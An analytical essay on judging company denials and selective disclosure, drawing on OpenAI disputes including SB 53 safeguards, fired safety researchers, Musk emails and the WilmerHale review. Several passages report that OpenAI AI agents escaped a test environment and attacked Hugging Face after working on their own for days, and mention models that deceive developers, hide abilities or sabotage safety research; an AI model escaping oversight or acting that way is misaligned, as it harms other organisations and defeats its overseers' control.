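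The assessments also continued. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a published policy that sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are and sets out what the company must do at each level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model had met the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first time the company had placed any model at that level.

OpenAI has also confirmed this kind of change before. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had broken up a team created to promote its mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, and had moved the seven members to other teams. OpenAI confirmed to TechCrunch that they had new roles (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). This makes its denial here more credible than it would be if the company denied every such report. By August,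 though, OpenAI had more to lose from admitting such a change, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face weeks earlier and it was preparing to go public.

TNW also argued that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, while specialists who sit with the engineers may catch problems sooner. That may be true, and it would be a reason to think splitting up the team was wise, but it doesn't support OpenAI's position that it hadn't disbanded the team.

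The mission alignment case also makes it harder to defend OpenAI on the grounds that nobody seems to have lost a job, because those seven people kept their jobs and their team was still gone. OpenAI also uses "team" loosely. If a team can exist with its work spread across other groups and no named head, it is hard to say what disbanding it would involve, so the denial commits the company to less than it seems to.

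### Does disputing the word concede the facts?

People who distrust a company often argue that it disputed only the word and therefore conceded the facts. In this case the argument would run:

1. The Financial Times reported certain facts and described them as the disbanding of a team.
2. OpenAI objected to "disbanded" and contradicted none of those facts.
3. If any of them had been false, OpenAI would have said so.
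4. Therefore OpenAI has conceded the facts.

Rejecting a description can also dispute the facts, because a word like "disbanded" has factual content. If the members of a team still work together under a new manager, the team hasn't been disbanded, and someone who rejects the word may be saying that. Rejecting a word such as "reckless", which mostly expresses a judgement, is more likely to leave the facts undisputed.

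OpenAI probably contradicted something else as well. Engadget's unattributed remark, if it came from the company, contradicts the report that the work had moved. Even the on-record statement doesn't quite support TNW's description of the arrangement as "not in dispute". The Financial Times had reported that the people now responsible were in existing teams. OpenAI said that it had research leaders and named the person they report to. That is compatible with the newspaper's account, but also with a single Preparedness team divided into three groups.

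The weakest step is the assumption that OpenAI would have corrected any false fact. A press officer who objects to a headline may not address the rest of the article. TNW hadn't asked OpenAI any questions before publishing, so OpenAI hadn't ignored any question from TNW about the details. The assumption is much safer when a reporter has sent the company each fact separately, with time to answer, and the company has objected only to the description.

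Even if all of this were right, it would show that the facts were probably true, not that OpenAI had admitted them. The court rule that treats undenied allegations as admitted doesn't apply to press statements, so an article headlined "OpenAI admits splitting up safety team" would have been wrong.

OpenAI could have badly undermined the Financial Times's report with one sentence saying that the same people were still working together under a new head. It didn't say that on the record, which makes the report somewhat more likely to be true.

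### Words that decide whether a promise applies

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. At a summit in Seoul the year before, the company had promised to publish safety evaluations of its frontier models when it launched them. Asked about the missing report, OpenAI told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", according to Obsolete. Everyone agreed that there was no report, so the only dispute was over the word "frontier". Readers still need to know whether it applied to GPT-4.1 to tell whether OpenAI broke its promise.

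The reader also needs a definition of a word like this, preferably one written before the argument began, or at least evidence of how the company has used the word elsewhere. Obsolete pointed out that OpenAI had released DeepResearch, a tool for searching the web, weeks before publishing a safety report that called it a frontier model. This suggests that OpenAI didn't hold back reports only for non-frontier models, though it doesn't make GPT-4.1 a frontier model.

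Such disputes became more serious in January 2026, when a California law called SB 53 came into force. It requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and it bans misleading statements about compliance. Within weeks, OpenAI was in a dispute over what its framework meant.

On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Altman called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required at that level. Such safeguards protect against a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. The group based its claim on published documents, not inside information, but OpenAI's reply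 shows how a company can dispute both the meaning of a rule and the facts.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that The Midas Project read the framework as requiring the safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI called this a misreading but acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report published with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in "proxy evaluations", which test something related in place of the ability itself, and that internal experts agreed.

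Whether the framework required the safeguards therefore depends on what the rule means and on what the model could do:

| | The model had long-range autonomy | The model lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project's reading | Required | Required |
| OpenAI's reading | Required | Not required |

OpenAI needs to be right about both the rule and the evidence on autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, thought it was wrong about the rule and wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project also questioned the evidence on autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was working on better tests.

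OpenAI published its clarification with the model, so it did not invent this reading of its safety rule in response to the accusation. Fortune later updated Nolan's article to make this clearer and changed the headline to show that OpenAI disputed the allegation. OpenAI also deserves credit for admitting that the drafting was unclear. But the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before releasing the model, and that seems right. A developer that can explain its safety rule on launch day, when it already knows how the model performed, has a good deal of freedom to choose an explanation that lets the launch go ahead.

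OpenAI was also more cautious about uncertainty over cybersecurity than over autonomy. In the model's safety report, OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but was treating the model as High as a precaution. It also lacked a definitive measure of autonomy, but there it relied on the proxy tests and treated the ability as absent. The tests and the experts' opinions were real evidence, and a company that assumed the worst on every measure would soon make separate levels useless. Even so, OpenAI took the less cautious approach to autonomy, where assuming the ability was present would have triggered the misalignment safeguards.

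### After the Hugging Face attack

In July the two models that broke into Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). His point about those models is a good one, since OpenAI's own reading of the framework would require the safeguards for them. But their autonomy is little evidence of whether GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, had the same ability in February.

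The attack started another argument about the framework's wording. Several safety experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI didn't answer her specific questions about this, but called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after its review. Johnston himself saw room for dispute, because the threshold refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. In September, OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model it was placing at Critical. This implied that it hadn't placed GPT-5.6 Sol there, an answer it hadn't given Fortune in July.

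In February the California Attorney General's office declined to tell Fortune whether it was investigating the SB 53 allegation. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI, but over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. In the introduction, the state accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with its own internal policies but doesn't mention SB 53 or GPT-5.3-Codex. The suit makes the Midas Project's general complaint look more serious, but it doesn't show who was right about the Codex release.

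In the lawsuit, the accuser disputes the description. Boone (2026) recalls in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI had announced an "unprecedented cyber incident". The state's lawyers dismiss talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and call the attack "entirely foreseeable". Both descriptions could be accurate, because people can foresee something that has never happened before. Apart from the adjectives, the two sides agree that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked another company. The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents were already getting out. OpenAI could have ignored a sign only if someone there saw it, and staff messages from those weeks could show whether anyone did.

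## Counter-accusations against the insider

A company can also answer an insider by accusing the insider of something. A counter-accusation is a reply that alleges misconduct, bad motive or unreliability on the insider's part. The invented company that cut its safety testing from six weeks to one might say any of these things about its former employee:

- "He has been angry with us since he missed a promotion." This is a claim about motive.
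- "We dismissed him for copying confidential files." This is a claim about misconduct.
- "There is a good deal more to his departure than he has told you." This hints at worse facts without stating them.

Accusing the employee of being angry, falsifying records or copying files doesn't show how long the testing took. The first two accusations can still matter if the allegation rests on his word, because an angry man has a reason to exaggerate and a man who has falsified records may do so again. Copying files breaks a rule but isn't a lie, and if anything makes it more likely that he has seen the test logs.

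Attacks on an insider matter less when documents support the claim. After Haugen testified in 2021, Facebook replied that she had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. But much of her testimony came from Facebook's own research, which anyone with the documents could read, so the objection was less serious than it would have been if she had been describing such meetings from memory.

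The hint is the weakest of the three as evidence, because readers can't check it and the insider can't answer it. It can still do great damage because, by Grice's reasoning, readers assume a company wouldn't mention undisclosed facts unless they were important, and then imagine what those facts might be.

An accusation against an insider becomes directly relevant when the dispute is about the insider's own dismissal. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed plans to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT. According to the radio station KFGO, OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male coworker, and she called the accusation "absolutely false". If she did discriminate, that would be another explanation for the firing, so the accusation matters a lot in judging whether OpenAI fired her for opposing the plans, though not in judging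 whether the plans were a bad idea.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in. Wang co-led the work on safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

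All three spoke publicly about the dangers of AI in the days after Coxon's resignation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes Balesni's post that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that the company also alleged a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI didn't name the researchers, but the Journal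 soon did, citing anonymous sources.

Outsiders drew conclusions before they had much evidence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, saying that it "looks like they're firing whistleblowers". At that point nobody had reported what the allegedly leaked information was, and none of the three researchers had publicly claimed to be a whistleblower.

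Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with a four-page open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. They explained their conduct and warned that the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak. Each also posted an explanation on X.

OpenAI gave TechCrunch an internal memo, attributed to a research leader, that praised the three fired researchers and denied retaliation. On 9 October it published a similar statement on X. According to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026), OpenAI said it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and stood by its decision.

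| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's explanation | OpenAI's public response to that explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still developing the rules for the investigation | Called its policies "clear" and its procedures "established" |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | None |
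| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people supported his work with other companies; he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details | None |

### What OpenAI denied and what it left open

OpenAI's clearest denial was about its motive for the dismissals: "These decisions were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out." This denial is specific enough that it could be disproved by evidence such as an executive's message ordering the dismissals because of the September posts. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) also quotes a broader assurance that OpenAI has never fired anyone for raising concerns.

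But the letter doesn't say that OpenAI fired the three for raising concerns. Korbak and Balesni said OpenAI had objected to their contact with outside safety groups. OpenAI's denial doesn't contradict Korbak's account, because it could be true even if OpenAI dismissed him for the way he talked to METR. It comes closer to contradicting Balesni's further claim that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

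METR's role is also unclear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) recounts that OpenAI told TechCrunch the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that such sharing was part of it. But Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. Both reports could be right if OpenAI meant a different group or preferred not to name METR.

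OpenAI also made a single charge, a "significant breach of trust," against three people with very different stories. Opening an executive's email is quite different from telling an evaluator too much, and the charge could describe what one of the three people did or what all of them did. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI considers Wang's account false, incomplete, or true and still grounds for dismissal.

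The phrase "beyond what's outlined in the letter" hints at worse facts without identifying a false sentence in the letter or specifying what the letter omits. It also leaves the researchers guessing at the charges. They denied giving The Information the material for an article about OpenAI's newest models becoming harder to monitor, though OpenAI hadn't publicly accused them of that. They also mentioned rumours about a shared "board-level memo" and said OpenAI had never asked them about it. OpenAI should have asked them if it relied on the memo, and otherwise could have ended the rumour by saying that it didn't.

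The three researchers' own wording deserves the same scrutiny. "We were not the source of the leak" is a specific denial. Their letter is less definite about outside contacts. They write that they don't "believe" they went outside the mandates of their jobs, that Korbak "made every effort" to follow policy, and that Balesni acted within the company's "norms as they stood at the time". These statements could all be true even if the researchers had broken a written rule.

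OpenAI wrote about policies, and the researchers wrote a good deal about norms. Both accounts could be largely true if staff had routinely shared things with evaluators against the written rules. OpenAI could then prove a policy violation and still have trouble explaining why it dismissed people without a warning.

### The best case for each side

OpenAI's best argument is that speaking out doesn't explain why it fired these three. By the letter's own count, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition to pace AI development, and there is no sign that the company dismissed them as a group. Korbak's post about being allowed to criticise OpenAI also suggests that open dissent was normal there, at least until September. If OpenAI had wanted to silence critics, it could have chosen from many others, including some with less access to sensitive material.

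OpenAI also has good reason to control what its staff share, even with well-meaning people. Evaluators such as METR need access to unreleased models and private records, and OpenAI will find it harder to give them that access if its staff decide what else to pass on. The company may hold messages that show what the three researchers sent and to whom, but privacy may limit what it can publish about individuals. The researchers know more than the public does, and they too had reasons to leave out whatever made them look worst.

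The main reason to believe the researchers is that they gave specific details that could be checked. If Wang's account is true, OpenAI's IT department should have her request to remove the access, and the executive should have her message reporting the mistake. Balesni wrote that he had discussed his work with board members and top executives. Inventing that would have been reckless, because the people he was writing to could ask them. OpenAI has the records that could refute these details, and its public replies didn't dispute any of them.

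OpenAI's silence doesn't show that the details are true, but its charge is so vague that the researchers couldn't disprove it even if they were innocent. Korbak said OpenAI gave him his reason only orally, with no further details. OpenAI also declined to tell TechCrunch which policies the researchers had broken. Privacy is a better excuse for withholding Korbak's messages than for withholding the rule, because OpenAI could have published its policy on contact with outside evaluators without discussing anyone.

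That omission also supports the letter's warning about fear among the remaining staff, whatever the reason for the dismissals. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, so the easiest course is to have fewer of them. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. According to the memo, OpenAI agreed with the letter's recommendations, but that agreement doesn't tell staff where the limits are.

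The letter warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, but in November OpenAI included METR among its new embedded assessors. This makes it less likely that OpenAI wanted to be rid of METR altogether, though it may still have objected to how freely Korbak spoke to METR.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it wasn't clear what the two had supposedly leaked.

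Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the superalignment team, gave his side in a podcast interview that June. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and had received a formal warning after sharing it with board members. The official reason for his dismissal was mainly a different document, about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive, and that when he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

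He also said OpenAI had told him that the security memo was the reason this was "a firing and not a warning". *OpenAI #8*, a blog post from that month, concluded that if he was telling the truth, OpenAI had come close to admitting retaliation. Its author had not seen a denial. In July, OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal.

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, OpenAI's 2026 assurance that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns is false. But the evidence for the crucial remark is his memory of a conversation, and he had strong reason to remember it unfavourably to OpenAI. His case is also weak evidence about Korbak, Wang and Balesni, because a company with many secrets and many outside collaborators will have more than one dispute about sharing information, and some of its accusations will be justified.

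### Telling retaliation from ordinary discipline

A dismissal can involve both a real violation and retaliation. Managers who are angry with a critic may search the critic's messages and find a breach they would have ignored in someone else. It helps to ask whether OpenAI would have dismissed an employee it had no quarrel with for the same conduct. California's whistleblower law applies a similar test. If a worker shows that protected whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. Conversations with METR, a private non-profit, might not count as protected whistleblowing.

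The known timing fits either explanation. The dismissals came within about three weeks of the critical posts, but also within about a month of METR's report and The Information's article, either of which could have prompted a search for leaks. It would help to know when OpenAI opened its investigation. If it began in August, the September posts didn't cause it, though they could still have affected the punishment. In Aschenbrenner's case, about six months passed between his sharing the document and his dismissal. That delay looks much more suspicious if OpenAI had known about the document all along than if it had only just found out.

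How OpenAI treated similar conduct would be better evidence. Other employees presumably also spoke to METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and others must have opened emails not meant for them. If OpenAI only warned those employees but dismissed Korbak and Wang, it would need to show what made Korbak's and Wang's conduct worse. It would also need to justify treating Balesni more harshly than any executive who knew what Balesni was sharing and approved it.

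Dated copies of the written rules would show whether there was a violation at all. The letter says that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. A June policy requiring approval before anyone sent material to METR would badly damage Korbak's defence, but if OpenAI issued the policy in September, after METR had published its report, that would damage OpenAI's case.

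Someone outside OpenAI's management would have to compare these records, with access to the full investigation file and the three researchers. Bot Mutiny knew of no outside review by 11 October, and no later lawsuit or disclosure appears to have settled the dispute. The Safety and Security Committee could ask for the file, but the committee is part of OpenAI's board. Balesni says he discussed his work with board members, so some committee members may be witnesses. A court or an arbitrator would be more independent and could make OpenAI state the charge against each person separately.

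## Selective release of documents and findings

A company accused by an insider can also publish some of the records itself. In September 2021, days before Haugen revealed her name, Facebook posted two slide decks of its research on Instagram and teenagers, and argued in accompanying notes that the slides made the findings sound worse than they were. The Wall Street Journal responded by publishing six documents from the same leak.

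Selective release means publishing some records or findings while holding back others that bear on the same question. Companies almost never publish all of them. The invented company that cut its testing from six weeks to one might publish an engineer's email praising the new test software and hold back the same engineer's plea for two more weeks of testing. Both emails are genuine, but a reader who sees only the first will get the wrong idea, and the company is paltering if it intends that.

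Redaction, or blacking out text, is lawful and often necessary when the text contains private details or trade secrets. Readers can see where text has been redacted, but they usually can't tell whether the black bar hides a phone number or an embarrassing sentence. If the company leaves out a whole email, nothing in the release shows that it is missing.

Insiders who leak documents are selective too. They copy what they can reach and what alarmed them, and they may leave out a memo showing that a colleague fixed the problem. The company has the other documents, though, so its complaint about cherry-picking is much more convincing when it publishes what the insider left out.

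### When silence implies the worst

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published an argument that hiding bad news shouldn't work. Suppose a law firm reviews a company's conduct and gives it a score from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), with each score equally likely. The company can publish the score for free or say nothing, but it can't publish a false one. It wants readers to think its score is high, and readers know all this.

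If readers learned nothing from silence, they would assume that a silent company had the average score of 3. A company with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by publishing its score. Once those companies publish, readers know that a silent company has a 3 or less, and they lower their estimate.

| Scores a silent company might have | Readers' estimate | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 3 | Companies with 4 or 5 |
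| 1, 2 or 3 | 2 | Companies with 3 |
| 1 or 2 | 1.5 | Companies with 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Careful readers can work through all four rows before any company decides anything, so they treat silence as a 1. Economists call this unravelling. The same reasoning suggests that when a company publishes five emails out of thousands, readers should assume the others would help it less.

The result depends on conditions that often fail. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) list two of them. The first is that the company always has the information and everyone knows it, and the second is that disclosure costs nothing. Suppose readers think there is an even chance that no review took place. They then can't tell a silent company with a 1 or a 2 from one that has nothing to publish. Their best estimate for a silent company is (0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) ÷ 0.7, or about 2.6. A company with a 2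 therefore looks better by keeping quiet, and a company with a 3 still publishes.

The unravelling also stops if publishing would harm the company enough. In the third row of the table, a company with a 2 gains only half a point by publishing. If the harm would outweigh that gain, the company stays silent, and readers can no longer conclude that a silent company has a 1. Publishing a law firm's findings can do serious harm, because a company that publishes its lawyers' advice may lose the right to keep related material from opponents in court.

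Readers also have to be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game much like the example above. One participant, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to another, the receiver, or show nothing. The sender couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the sender earned more when the guess was high.

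Senders showed the high numbers and withheld the low ones. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough when a sender showed no number, so senders gained by withholding low numbers. Senders seem to have understood this, because their beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average. Receivers did better when they got repeated feedback, which newspaper readers rarely get. Someone who reads a company's chosen emails may wait years to find out what else was in the file, or never find out. The receivers also knew there was a number to hide, whereas the public often doesn't know that a document exists.

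### The emails OpenAI published about Musk

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman at the end of February 2024, alleging that they had abandoned an agreement to develop AI as a nonprofit for the public's benefit. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and by then ran a competitor, xAI.

In March OpenAI (2024) replied with a blog post and several of Musk's old emails. It wrote that Musk had agreed in 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit company. It also wrote that he had wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hits back at Elon Musk, saying he supported its for-profit ambitions* (2024) noted that the emails were partly redacted. Fortune (2024) called them a "brief selection" and reported OpenAI's warning that more embarrassing documents would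 follow if the case reached discovery, when each side must hand over relevant records.

The emails were good evidence of what Musk had written, since he had his own copies and could have exposed a forgery. But OpenAI hadn't published what the other founders wrote in private, so the emails were much weaker evidence of what those founders had been thinking.

In December OpenAI (2024) published a larger set of documents, including a timeline, text messages and the registration papers of a for-profit company that Musk's wealth manager had created in September 2017. The registration papers are hard to reconcile with the idea that Musk opposed any for-profit on principle.

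The December post also contains the email exchange that helps Musk most. On 20 September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at most tasks. Musk replied the same day, "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit," and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

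OpenAI printed all of this, but its account of the exchange quotes only Musk's lines that discussions were over and that he wasn't issuing an ultimatum. Someone who skimmed the headings and the narrative would miss his demand and Altman's answer. The text of the March post doesn't mention the exchange. It says that Musk and the others decided on a for-profit "in late 2017", whereas the December timeline puts their agreement in the summer. The summer fits the emails better, because by late September Musk had given the others a choice between leaving and keeping OpenAI a nonprofit.

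The emails do suggest that he preferred a for-profit he controlled, and OpenAI was right about that. But nothing in its March post indicated that he had ever asked for the opposite.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the whole email in December, but not much, because the founders' quarrel over control was already public through the lawsuit, as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reported. The online compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines emails from the court case with those from OpenAI's two posts. It is better to read the emails there than through either side's commentary.

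### Brockman's journal

Discovery also embarrassed OpenAI. Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal, and passages from it became public in January 2026 along with his sworn testimony about it. Swift (2026), in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*, thought the journal was likely to be a major problem for the defence.

OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints his lawyers' quotations next to longer passages from the same records. This is a good way to answer such quotations because readers can judge the cuts for themselves.

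The first comparison favours OpenAI. Musk's lawyers wrote that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. In the notes of the September 2017 call, Musk talks about how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is also a B-corp or C-corp, two kinds of for-profit company. The lawyers left out the transition from a non-profit, which badly changes the meaning. But OpenAI also overreaches in its commentary by crediting Sutskever, not Musk, with suggesting that the for-profit should have a connection to the mission. Musk had raised the philanthropic purpose first and said they mustn't lose the "moral high ground".

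Context helps OpenAI less with Brockman's entry of 6 November 2017. He wrote that they couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". The Next Web shortened this to a commitment that was "a lie", leaving out the condition. Brockman was warning himself against making a promise, and OpenAI says he and Sutskever never made it.

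A few lines later, though, Brockman wrote that he couldn't see them turning OpenAI into a for-profit without a nasty fight, and that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". OpenAI explains that the founders were considering Musk's terms, thought it would be deceptive to accept them and then change the structure, and so turned them down. That is a plausible reading of "will". But Brockman seems to have expected Musk not to know that they preferred a for-profit, which is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that this preference "was not a secret".

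OpenAI's version has its own cut directly after that sentence, marked "[...]". The missing text may be irrelevant or private, but a company that accuses someone of quoting selectively should explain a cut there.

According to The Next Web, OpenAI's lawyers also argued that Musk's side had picked the diary entries from hundreds of pages of reflective writing full of self-doubt. This is a reasonable objection, and Musk's lawyers could fairly have made a similar one about how OpenAI handled his September email.

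A reader who applied Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning in March 2024 would have assumed that OpenAI's unpublished records were less flattering than the published ones. The journal was indeed less flattering, but most innocent people would also keep their diaries private.

### The WilmerHale review

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, writing that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. The directors who removed him were Sutskever, Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, AI policy researcher Helen Toner and technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to take Altman back. Toner and McCauley left the board. Two new directors, former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale.

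On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced that the review was complete and that the board had full confidence in Altman. OpenAI published a summary a few paragraphs long. WilmerHale had conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents, but the company released none of them.

According to the summary, Altman's removal resulted from a breakdown in trust between him and the old board, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. The old board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. It had stayed within its broad discretion, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

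Conduct can be bad enough to justify dismissing someone without making dismissal compulsory, so that last phrase doesn't mean that WilmerHale cleared Altman, although many readers took it that way. The summary also states that the old board's public announcement accurately recounted its reasons, and the announcement cited a lack of candour. So WilmerHale apparently accepted that the directors dismissed Altman because they thought he hadn't been candid with them, but the summary doesn't say whether they were right. Its list of matters that played no part in the dismissal includes statements to investors, customers and business partners but not statements to the board.

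OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) quotes Taylor telling reporters on a call that the review had concluded the old directors "acted in good faith", a phrase that doesn't appear in the summary.

### The exchange with Toner and McCauley

Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that Altman's long-standing behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols, and that senior leaders had privately told the board of "a toxic culture of lying". They also complained that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify its conclusion and hadn't released the investigation report. Toner added in a podcast interview the same week that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the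 company's safety processes.

Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist a few days later. They rejected the two women's claims, described the scale of the review and pointed out that both women had contributed to it. They wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern made replacing Altman necessary, and they quoted its finding about product safety. They said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact.

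The finding they quoted supports less than they concluded from it. It describes why the old board acted, and Toner and McCauley had not claimed to have dismissed Altman over a dangerous product. A director who thought Altman had misled her about safety procedures could truthfully have told WilmerHale that she voted to remove him because she no longer trusted him. Both the finding and her complaint would then be accurate.

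Taylor and Summers wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. That may explain why Altman didn't think the board needed to know beforehand, but it doesn't contradict Toner's statement about Twitter. Their experience of Altman is first-hand evidence, but it comes from the months after he had lost his job over candour, when he had good reason to be careful with a new board.

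OpenAI had legitimate reasons to publish so little. Witnesses may have spoken freely because they expected confidentiality, and Musk had sued a week before the summary came out, so his lawyers would have read anything more it published. These reasons justify withholding transcripts and internal messages much better than they justify omitting a one-sentence conclusion about candour.

### What The New Yorker reported

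In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Tech Brew, they reported that the WilmerHale review hadn't produced a written report.

People had assumed for two years that WilmerHale had written a report on its review. OODA Loop had written that the lawyers submitted their report, and Toner and McCauley had asked why OpenAI withheld it. OpenAI never mentioned a report in its announcement. It said that WilmerHale had "briefed" the committee several times and headed the text "Summary of WilmerHale review & findings", so readers naturally supposed that there was a longer document.

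Boards sometimes ask lawyers to report orally so that nothing sensitive can surface in a lawsuit, so the choice doesn't prove that this board had something to hide. But settling for briefings limited what the public could learn from the start, because it left OpenAI without a full report to publish when people demanded one. It also makes the summary harder to check, because even someone with access to OpenAI's files would have no full statement of WilmerHale's conclusions to compare it with.

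The New Yorker also described memos and notes by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who worked there before he co-founded Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine calling them "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Tech Brew retells one example. When Microsoft invested in 2019, Amodei's top safety demand was a clause requiring OpenAI to stop competing with any rival that came closer to building AGI safely, and to help it. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft could veto any merger with such a rival. The contract would show whether he was right about the veto, but not whether Altman had misled him about it.

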